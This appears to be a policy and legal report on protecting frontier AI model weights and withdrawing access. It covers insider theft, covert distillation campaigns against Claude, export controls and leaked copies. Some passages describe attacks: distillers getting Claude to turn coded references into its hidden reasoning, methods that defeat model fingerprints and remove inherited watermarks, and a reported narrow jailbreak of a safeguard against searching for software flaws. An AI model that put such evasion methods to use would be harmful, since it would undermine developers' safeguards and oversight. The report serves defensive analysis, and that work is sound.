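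Decoy files help detect such intruders. A decoy might be a large file of random numbers, named after the developer's next model. No real task uses it, so anyone who opens it is probably snooping. Decoys are inexpensive and cause few false alarms once backup software is set to skip them. Very few people should know which files are fake, because an insider who knows will avoid them.

A trusted employee can also steal in ways that look like office work. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) cites the case of Linwei Ding, who in January 2026 became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, for taking confidential files from Google. According to prosecutors, Ding pasted text into a notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the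 office while he was in China. A terabyte of weights could not be copied through a notes program, but comparing badge records with login locations might have exposed Ding sooner.

Under the EU Code's six-monthly review of access permissions, a contractor could keep access for months after leaving, so a contractor's account should expire with the contract. The people who administer the weights should also be unable to edit the log.

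### Who the customers are

Most customers give a developer little more than an email address and a payment card. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes proxy services, known as "transfer stations", that open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then resell access in countries where Anthropic does not sell. Anthropic can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of resale, or of use from one of these countries, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

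These checks make fraud harder, but a reseller can pay a real person to pass them, and a stolen API key is linked to its legitimate owner's identity. Developers therefore also look for links between accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed suspicious traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), suggests watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more use than their price suggests.

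Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that ran more than 4,700 fake dating profiles on Claude and advertised them as real people. The profiles talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single exchange revealed the fraud.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

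Distillation is legitimate when a developer uses its own large model to train a smaller one. The American developers object to rivals who covertly distill their models through fake accounts. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. The figures in the table come from its February and September reports and from a June letter to two senators, which Music Business Worldwide describes in *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

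| Disclosed | Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies | Not given |
| | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | | Not given |
| | MiniMax | Over 13 million | | Not given |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | May to July |
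| | Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | May to July |
| | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | Not given | 14 days in July |
| | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | 17 days in June and July |
| | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days in March and April |

The June figures for Alibaba average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. At the peak reported in September, the rate was above 800, which is much easier to spot. The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they should not be added. The second count is five times the first but covers a period only twice as long, so either the campaign grew quickly or Anthropic found traffic it had missed.

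The companies mostly wanted the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, which is valuable training material. Anthropic returns a summary of it, with a coded reference to the full version. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Both also forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. SenseTime, another of the seven companies in the September report, bought transcripts from data vendors. No identity check by Anthropic would have caught that purchase, because the users who wrote the questions may have been genuine customers of someone else's app.

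OpenAI has described alleged copying methods but does not appear to have published comparable counts. In a 12 February memo to a House committee, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, Taipei Times (2026) reports. As quoted by Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and used third-party routers to get around its access restrictions. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that OpenAI described a move from copying reasoning to longer processes that generate, clean and rank training data.

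The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-run Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. China's commerce ministry replied to the American agencies on 9 September. It called their allegations groundless and said that distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

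### What outsiders could check

No outsider appears to have checked Anthropic's counts against its raw records. The company uses network addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching observations by other firms to attribute the campaigns. In February it traced some accounts to named researchers. Investigators normally use this kind of evidence, but Anthropic holds nearly all of it. The company also has an interest in the outcome, since it wants Congress to penalise the Chinese laboratories and tighten controls on chips.

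The agencies' advisory gives some support. It names six companies, five of which are also in Anthropic's September report, but it does not make clear how much the agencies found out themselves. Some of its details are also wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The list for Moonshot includes a model whose weights OpenAI publishes under a permissive licence.

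*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) gives better independent evidence, from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. The documents describe researchers using American models to produce training material, and companies building software to automate the work. This makes the practice hard to doubt, though it doesn't confirm the number of accounts or exchanges.

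It is less clear how much the Chinese companies gained. The advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of their development. In April, Toner thought it was probably not the main reason they keep up, and pointed to their own innovation. Her view seems to fit the public evidence better, although she gave it before Anthropic published its largest figures.

### Which law reaches distillation

Distillation generally falls outside the duty to secure model weights because the weights never leave the developer. As Toner put it, the technique cannot be used to "steal" a model wholesale. The EU Code's wording is slightly broader, since it also covers unauthorised access to a model, but it is mainly about people who gain access to the model itself, not customers who lie when they sign up.

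Contract law applies most directly. The developers' terms forbid using their models to build competing ones, so distillation by a customer is a breach. But the developer must identify a customer who used a false name and then enforce a judgment, probably in China. A company that buys transcripts from a vendor may never have agreed to the terms.

A trade secret claim is possible, although American law allows reverse engineering of a product obtained honestly, and the answers a developer sends to its customers are hardly secret. But a federal appeals court held in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) that using software to collect insurance quotes in bulk could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. The claim looks strongest for Claude's hidden reasoning, because Anthropic took steps to conceal it and the companies allegedly worked around them. Copyright is a weaker basis, since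 American law does not protect text written entirely by a machine.

Criminal law mostly covers how someone gains access to a model. Using stolen cards and API keys is fraud whatever the thief does with the model's answers, and using a stolen key can also count as unauthorised access under computer-misuse law. Breaking the terms of service with an honestly opened account is probably not a crime in the United States. The Reuters report describes distillation as "not illegal", which is true of the technique, but some of the things people do to carry it out are illegal.

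Congress may add a specific law. In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging it to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. That month the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published recommendations on sharing threat information and penalizing "illicit extraction". The executive branch had threatened trade sanctions but imposed none by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Such laws have a safety purpose as well as a commercial one. Anthropic says its experiments show that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges hardly mention those subjects, without passing on Claude's safeguards.

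### Recognising a stolen copy

If a suspect model's weights are available, the developer of the original model can compare them with its own. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so a modified copy still resembles the original. The comparison can be disputed, though. In 2025 an anonymous group claimed that statistics of the weights in a Huawei model closely matched those of Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei denied copying it.

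A thief who keeps the stolen weights private may still let people use the model. To help detect this, the developer can train the model to give odd, fixed answers to certain secret questions, called fingerprints, and check for them through an ordinary chat window. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into a model with eight billion parameters and found that they persisted after standard further training. Later that year, in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery and others showed that a thief who controls the service can completely defeat ten recent fingerprinting methods with little loss of quality, for instance by suppressing the fingerprint answers. Fingerprints are therefore good at catching careless thieves, but a developer shouldn't count on them against a capable state.

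To detect distillation, a developer can watermark its model's answers. As the model generates text, the developer's software uses a secret key to slightly favour some words over others. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can count the favoured words. A model trained on enough of this text will also favour those words. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues could detect such training when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, with less than a one in 100,000 chance of a false match.

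That test did not include a distiller trying to remove the watermark. Pan and colleagues tested this in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). They found that either targeted rewording of the training text or correcting the student model's word choices as it generates text could remove the inherited watermark completely. The second method took little computation and preserved what the student had learned. Companies that already clean Claude's transcripts before training, as Zhipu allegedly does, could add a step like this.

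Even a clear match doesn't identify the thief. A watermark in a model's answers suggests distillation rather than a stolen file. To convince a court, the developer should deposit its secret questions or key with an independent party before any dispute. Otherwise the accused can claim that the developer chose the test after seeing the results. A model's claim to be Claude proves very little, because the internet contains a lot of text written by Claude.

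### Where the law requires monitoring

The EU Code comes closest to requiring logs of access to weights, through its register of copies and its copying alerts. The AI Act itself requires developers to keep track of serious incidents. The Code also requires "appropriate" monitoring of how the service is used after release, and gives privacy-preserving logs of questions and answers as one example.

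California's law requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A developer could hardly identify incidents without some monitoring, but the law does not prescribe any. No American or European law on frontier models expressly requires identity checks on every customer. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it does not appear to have finalised the rule. The checks would have covered customers who rent computing power, but probably not those who only buy answers from a model.

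### Privacy limits on watching customers

European data protection law allows a company to process personal data for security and fraud prevention if it uses no more data than it needs and deletes the data when it is no longer needed. Searching accounts for signs of distillation fits these conditions fairly well, but keeping every conversation indefinitely in case it proves useful does not. If a developer has agreed to handle a business customer's data only on the customer's instructions, it needs a separate legal basis for its own searches.

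The distillation cases show that monitoring can reveal a great deal about people who never dealt with the developer. Among the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded, Anthropic found surveillance footage of a man in Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database. Xiaomi's traffic included the names and contact details of hundreds of its users. Anthropic reasonably blames the companies that forwarded the data, but its own investigators read some of it and described it in a public report.

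Some business customers get zero data retention, a promise that the developer will keep none of their questions or answers. The developer can still run automatic filters on each request as it passes through and, if the contract allows, keep billing and timing records, but it cannot review the questions and answers later. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, some with possible military uses. It lists abuse of zero data retention among the ways such users avoid its controls, and argues that safe access to advanced biology needs at least basic records.

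Customers also have a strong argument against retention, because others can demand any records a developer keeps. In 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. The preservation order did not cover customers with zero retention. A sensible compromise would be for developers to check a customer's identity and business thoroughly before promising zero retention, and then keep only the exchanges that a filter flags as dangerous. The contract would have to state that exception plainly, because hiding it would make the promise deceptive.

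Identity checks create a privacy risk because thieves also want copies of passports. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a supplier might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents. A developer can reduce the risk by having a specialist check the document, recording only the result and deleting the image.

Sharing information between developers would expose campaigns spread across several services. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share what they find about distillation, but Anthropic thinks antitrust rules make this harder, according to Music Business Worldwide. The antitrust risk seems manageable for technical warnings, since US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Exchanging customer lists or prices would be much riskier.

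Another drawback, Toner warned, is that many measures against distillation would also flag legitimate users. In their advisory, the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, which could leave a wrongly suspected hospital or engineering firm with worse answers and no idea why. Blocking the request openly is safer, because an honest customer can then object. In the EU, an individual who loses something important through a fully automated decision generally has a right to human review.

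## Withdrawing a third party's access

How far a developer can cut off a customer or partner depends on what that party holds. A customer of an online service has only a password or API key, which the developer can cancel in seconds. A host or licensee (a company allowed to run the model itself) may have an encrypted copy of the weights, which the developer can refuse to unlock again. Once someone has an unencrypted copy, the developer has to rely on the courts and on websites' cooperation.

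| What the other party has | What the developer can do | Contract terms it needs | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account or API key | Cancel keys and sessions, close linked accounts, tell resellers | A right to suspend service at once for suspected misuse or a legal order | Answers already received |
| An encrypted copy | Withhold the decryption key, demand deletion | Control of the keys, a right to end the licence, a deadline for deletion | Copying while the file was unlocked |
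| A readable copy, held with permission | Demand deletion and evidence of it, sue if refused | Inspection rights, a ban on passing copies on | Copies the holder has not declared |
| A leaked or stolen copy | Send takedown requests, seek court orders | None, since it has no contract with a stranger | Copies it cannot find |

### Customers of an online service

Cancelling an API key blocks only new requests made with that key. A logged-in browser uses a separate session token, which can stay valid for days, and an agent on a long task may have its own temporary credential. The developer has to cancel these too and stop any running jobs. It also has to act promptly, which xAI failed to do when its key leaked.

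A banned customer can open a new account within minutes, so the developer should close every account it can link to the banned one. Resellers are harder to deal with because a reseller may send thousands of people's requests under one key, which makes them look like a single customer. The contract should require the reseller to identify and block any individual user within a fixed time. Without that term, the developer can stop one user only by cutting off the reseller and all its honest customers.

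In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and informed the US government. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (2026) attributes this to a Financial Times investigation, which also found that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, even though the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as linked to China's military.

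OpenAI told the newspaper that it blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access", it said, as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned companies wherever they are, yet it attributes the largest reported distillation campaign against its models to Alibaba. If that attribution is right, refusing to sell did not keep Alibaba out. OpenAI's approach depends on noticing misuse and ending access quickly, but the company does not appear to have published how many accounts it suspended or whether the same users came back.

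Some closures will affect honest customers. On 8 November many ChatGPT users, including some who paid $200 a month, reported that OpenAI had suddenly closed their accounts, in some cases without notice, according to Sina's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026). A developer has good reason not to warn a suspected distiller, who would use the notice period to collect more answers. That reason mostly disappears once the account is closed, so the developer can then name the rule it thinks the customer broke, offer a review by a person, and let the customer download their own files.

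### The order against Fable and Mythos

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and was available to far fewer customers. The order applied to foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those employed by Anthropic, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

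Anthropic cut off access for all users, though its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The order was based on export-control law, which the government was not previously known to have used against a particular frontier model. That law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. It is debatable whether answering questions through an API counts as an export, because the customer receives no copy of the software. The department lifted the order after 18 days, and no court appears to have ruled on the point.

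The government apparently believed that someone had found a way around the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from looking for software flaws. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and disagreed that this justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" (LBC, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). Two days before the order, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. That position is consistent with its complaint about the order, which was that the process was neither fair nor based on facts.

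The suspension quickly reached companies that resold access. Vercel, whose AI Gateway gives software developers one connection to many models, suspended Fable 5 for all its users and said it did not know "if or when" the model would return, as quoted in devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. The National Law Review analysis advised customers to look for less visible connections too, such as software that automatically adopts the newest model or falls back on a restricted one.

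Anthropic reopened Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with the large cloud hosts to follow. In exchange, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the lack of a set process for government approval as the main lesson for customers.

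Anthropic could withdraw a hosted model from everybody almost at once, but it could not withdraw it from only one class of users. To do that in future, it would need to know every user's nationality in advance, which means collecting passport information from a great many people. The same order against an open-weight model would have been nearly useless.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

On 14 August 2026 SpaceX, which also owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes a programming tool that offered OpenAI's models. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Twitter had broken a contract with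 OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms.

OpenAI described this as the longest notice the contract allowed. Access would end 76 days after the notice and exactly 90 days after the purchase closed. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026) gives the closing date. The contract probably set a 90-day limit that started with the change of ownership. Until the end date, OpenAI would keep supplying its existing models but no new ones. This is a sensible compromise when a developer distrusts a partner but has no emergency, because customers get time to move and the partner does not receive the most capable model.

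Ending the contract would not have stopped developers from using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, as IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) pointed out. If their requests passed through Cursor's systems, SpaceX might still have been able to collect the models' answers. To prevent this, OpenAI would also have had to bar its direct customers from using their keys in Cursor.

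OpenAI never cut off Cursor's access. On 12 November it extended that access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, now called Grok Build, and adds OpenAI's most capable model, Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Neither company has said what the protections are, so outsiders cannot tell whether they address OpenAI's original concerns.

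OpenAI may have won better terms by threatening to leave. Another possible explanation for the reversal, which Clubic relays from TechCrunch as a guess, is that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing. A developer that earns a lot from a reseller has a reason to overlook the reseller's breaches, and a contractual right to withdraw doesn't remove that reason.

### Notice and continuity

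None of the American frontier AI laws sets a notice period for withdrawing a model, so customers depend on their contracts for notice. A fair contract would promise months of notice if the developer withdraws access for commercial reasons, but allow immediate suspension for suspected misuse, a security emergency or a government order. It should define "suspected misuse" narrowly enough that the developer cannot use it to avoid giving notice.

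Some customers have duties of their own. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank that relies on an outside technology supplier for an important function must have a plan for leaving it, and the contract must provide a transition period. These measures help if the supplier ends the contract in the ordinary way, but they would have helped much less on 12 June, when customers lost Fable 5 with no warning. A bank or hospital needs a second model that it has already tested on the same work, preferably from another developer, because an order could cover everything one company sells.

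### Hosts and licensees with encrypted copies

If the developer controls the decryption key, as it might with the bank in Frankfurt, it can stop releasing the key. But a server that is already running the model no longer needs the key and could keep answering queries for weeks.

The usual solution is a short lease. The software requests permission from the key-release service to continue, say every 24 hours, and shuts down and clears its memory if permission is denied. The lease should also expire if the server loses contact, since otherwise the licensee could keep the model by disconnecting the server. A one-hour lease lets the developer end access within an hour, but a two-hour failure of its key service would stop every licensee's model. Such failures would hardly matter with a 30-day lease, but a licensee who is no longer trustworthy could keep the model for up to a month. Whatever the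 lease's length, the licensee must be unable to alter the software, which confidential computing is meant to ensure.

Copies on isolated government networks are the hardest to withdraw because the developer cannot reach them. A developer can avoid this problem by not handing over the weights. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only service in which OpenAI keeps full discretion over its safety systems and cleared staff are involved. A developer that hosts the model this way should find it much easier to end access than one that has handed over the weights, though the customer may be less willing to depend on a model somebody else can switch off.

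### Proof of deletion

When a licence ends, the contract normally requires the licensee to delete the weights and send a signed certificate confirming the deletion. The developer can sue if the certificate is false, but the certificate is weak proof that the weights are gone. Facebook obtained written assurances that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had deleted data taken from millions of users, but press reports in 2018 indicated that copies still existed.

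The strongest method is cryptographic erasure, which the developer must arrange in advance. If every copy was encrypted and the key never left protected hardware, the developer can make all the copies useless, including forgotten backups, by destroying the key. The developer then needs proof only that nobody extracted the key or the readable weights. That is easier than tracing every copy, but still not easy, given the attacks on protected hardware since 2025.

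The developer can at least test whether particular machines still hold a readable copy. In 2010 Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a "proof of secure erasure" for small devices. The checker sends the device enough random data to fill its whole memory, then asks it to compute a result that requires all of that data. A device that had secretly kept its old contents would have no room for the new data and would fail. The same test could in principle work on an AI server, though the checker would have to fill more than a terabyte of chip memory as well as the disks. But passing would show only that this server no longer held the weights, and an employee might have taken a copy home on a drive.

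In practice a developer has to combine weak evidence. It can compare the licensee's list of copies with its own delivery records, check the logs for transfers, inspect the backup system, and have someone watch the destruction of old drives. The agreement should include the right to make these checks from the start, because a licensee in a dispute has no reason to grant it.

### Leaked copies

After a leak, the developer has the best chance of containing it in the first few hours, before many people have downloaded the file. It should contact the site hosting the weights, then search engines and other model libraries, and ask them to block further uploads of the same file. Sites can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent have no central host to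 contact.

Copyright offers the fastest procedure. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American website that promptly removes material after a proper notice is protected from damages, so most sites remove the material before checking the claim. Meta used such notices after the LLaMA leak. If the uploader objects, the site normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant goes to court.

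A developer that sued might lose, because it is doubtful that copyright covers weights. American copyright requires a human author, and a computer calculates the weights automatically. The developer can reply that its engineers chose the data, the design and the settings that produced them. No American court appears to have decided the question. The developer has a stronger copyright claim to any code or documentation that leaked with the weights, but having those files removed would not remove the weights.

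Trade secret law fits weights much better, because it requires only that the information was valuable, secret and reasonably protected. A federal court can order people to stop using or sharing a stolen secret, and in extraordinary cases can have the copies seized without warning the holder. But trade secret law has no notice procedure like the one for copyright. Congress also specified that the 2016 federal trade secrets act does not count as intellectual property law for the purposes of other statutes. Websites can therefore invoke their general immunity for what users post, and a federal court accepted this defence in a 2018 case against the review site Glassdoor. The EU's Digital Services Act is more helpful, because it obliges hosting sites to accept notices about any illegal content.

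Widespread copying can also end trade secret protection for the weights. In 2004 a California appeals court refused to uphold a ban on republishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the program had already spread widely online. A court could still punish the thief, but it might refuse to restrain a stranger who downloaded the weights a month later. The more widely the weights spread, the weaker the developer's claim against further copying becomes.

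Some companies do not try to have a leaked model taken down. When Mistral's model appeared as "miqu", Arthur Mensch commented on the page, suggesting that the uploader consider giving credit. That was a reasonable response to the leak of an outdated model. If a leaked model could help someone build a weapon, takedown would be worth attempting even if it only delayed the less capable users.

### The "full shutdown" duty

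SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. In the final text, this meant stopping the model's training and every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to describe in its safety protocol when it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure.

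An early version of the bill defined a shutdown as covering all copies and derivatives of a model, but it was unclear whether that included copies other people had downloaded. Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not comply, so the shutdown duty would amount to a ban on publishing weights. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, then limited the duty to models under the developer's control.

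The change was fair to those developers, but it excluded stolen copies, for which a shutdown would matter most. A developer already has strong reasons to be able to stop its own servers. If a thief took the weights, the developer could comply fully with SB 1047 while the stolen copy kept running. The bill partly made up for this: it would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models. But that duty applied only to customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a stolen one takes far less.

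No American frontier AI law now in force requires a developer to be able to withdraw a model. California's SB 53 does not require shutdown, although a developer that promises it in its framework must keep that promise. An export-control order like the one of June 2026 forces a developer to stop providing access, using whatever technical means it has. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model.

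EU law goes further by allowing the Commission, under Article 93 of the AI Act, to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine it for refusing. Signatories of the Code also commit to withdrawing or recalling a model where necessary if its risks become unacceptable. Neither text expressly requires a developer to build the means in advance, but a developer that could not carry out a recall would struggle to argue that it had planned for one. A recall of published weights could stop only new downloads from the developer and cooperating sites.

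A workable duty would cover copies that the developer holds or has licensed, and would measure how quickly the developer can withdraw access to them. A regulator could require developers to show once a year how long they take to cut off one customer across all resellers, to cut off one host, and to cut off every user of a model. The test could use a dummy account and a dummy file, so no real customer would lose service. It would also have revealed before June that Anthropic lacked the ability to separate its users by nationality, which an order later depended on.

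## Export controls, government contracts and deliberate publication

A second set of duties comes from national-security law. The US government has applied both export controls and the terms of its own contracts to AI models, but as of early December 2026, very little of this law requires developers to guard their weights.

| Instrument | Status | Whom it binds on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Export rule on model weights, January 2025 | Removed on 19 November 2026 | Nobody |
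| Commerce Department letters to single companies | First known use on a frontier model in June 2026 | The company that receives one, until the department lifts it |
| Rule on selling AI chips to China, January 2026 | Took effect in January | Cloud companies that receive the chips |
| Defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 | In force | The Pentagon, and contractors once the terms are in their contracts |
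| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | In force | Federal agencies; developers take part by choice |
| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Signed | Nobody, in law |

### The export rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled items that companies need a licence to export to certain countries. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule mostly covered chips, but it also added an entry to the list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

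A company would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, BIS would normally have refused licences for exports to countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights trained abroad if the data centre was built around American AI chips.

The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. It would therefore have covered fewer models as open-weight developers caught up. In July 2026, US government evaluators judged the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. On that measure, only the newest closed models would still have needed a licence.

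According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the most advanced American weights could be stored abroad only "under stringent security conditions". This could have filled a gap in the state laws, which don't bind hosts, by keeping the weights out of foreign data centres with poor security.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, as Reason noted. On 13 May, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Industry and allied governments had protested, apparently more about the limits on chips than about those on weights, but BIS shelved the whole rule.

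The announcement was only a press release and an instruction not to enforce the rule, so the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

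### What export law controls now

The November rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide computing power above a set limit to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 760 NVIDIA H100 chips. A one-terabyte model fits on 13 of those, so a Chinese company could rent enough computing power to run more than 50 copies of a stolen model that size and stay under the limit. The rule is much better suited to slowing the training of new models than to preventing the use of stolen ones.

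Its legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it asked Congress for a law letting it control such rentals. Congress has not passed that law (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

A January 2026 rule allowed exports of NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, on nine conditions. One was that cloud companies receiving the chips commit not to transfer weights trained on them. This condition restricts the transfer of new models trained on the exported chips, but does not protect an American developer's weights from theft.

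Weights with no control-list entry of their own still fall under the general export rules, which forbid sending them to blacklisted companies or for certain military uses without a licence. BIS can also notify a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular item. The June order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was such a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this was the first time the Commerce Department treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. These letters need no public notice, so a developer can go from no export duty to a strict one within a day.

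### Exports that never leave the country

An export in the ordinary sense means sending or taking something out of the country, including electronically. A developer that copies controlled weights from California to a server in Frankfurt has exported them. American rules make an exception for data that stays encrypted from end to end, if no third party has the key and the data isn't deliberately stored in certain countries, including China. Giving someone the key can then count as an export. A developer could keep an encrypted backup in Frankfurt under this exception, but the exception would probably no longer apply once a host there decrypted the weights to run the model.

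Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Suppose a developer in San Francisco employs an Indian engineer on a work visa, and her job lets her open the weights file. If exporting the weights to India requires a licence, the company must get one before she opens the file. If she became a permanent resident of the United States, she would no longer count as a foreign person.

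A release has to reveal the technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count. An engineer who can only query the model through a restricted interface has arguably received nothing that needs a licence. The interfaces that RAND recommends to guard against insider theft would therefore also help a company comply with export law.

Weights may not count as "technology". The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't read, and people can't read weights either. BIS settled this in 2025 by listing weights as technology (the E in 4E091), but that entry no longer exists. The Harvard Law Review essay still argues that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. This seems the better reading, since an engineer with the weights can retrain and adapt the model, which a customer usually can't do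 with an ordinary program.

A developer would not normally need a licence for the Indian engineer today, but that could change quickly. According to Mayer Brown, the June letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a second letter two weeks later exempted them for Mythos 5 but did not address Fable 5.

Answering a customer's question is harder to describe as a release. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court little to decide.

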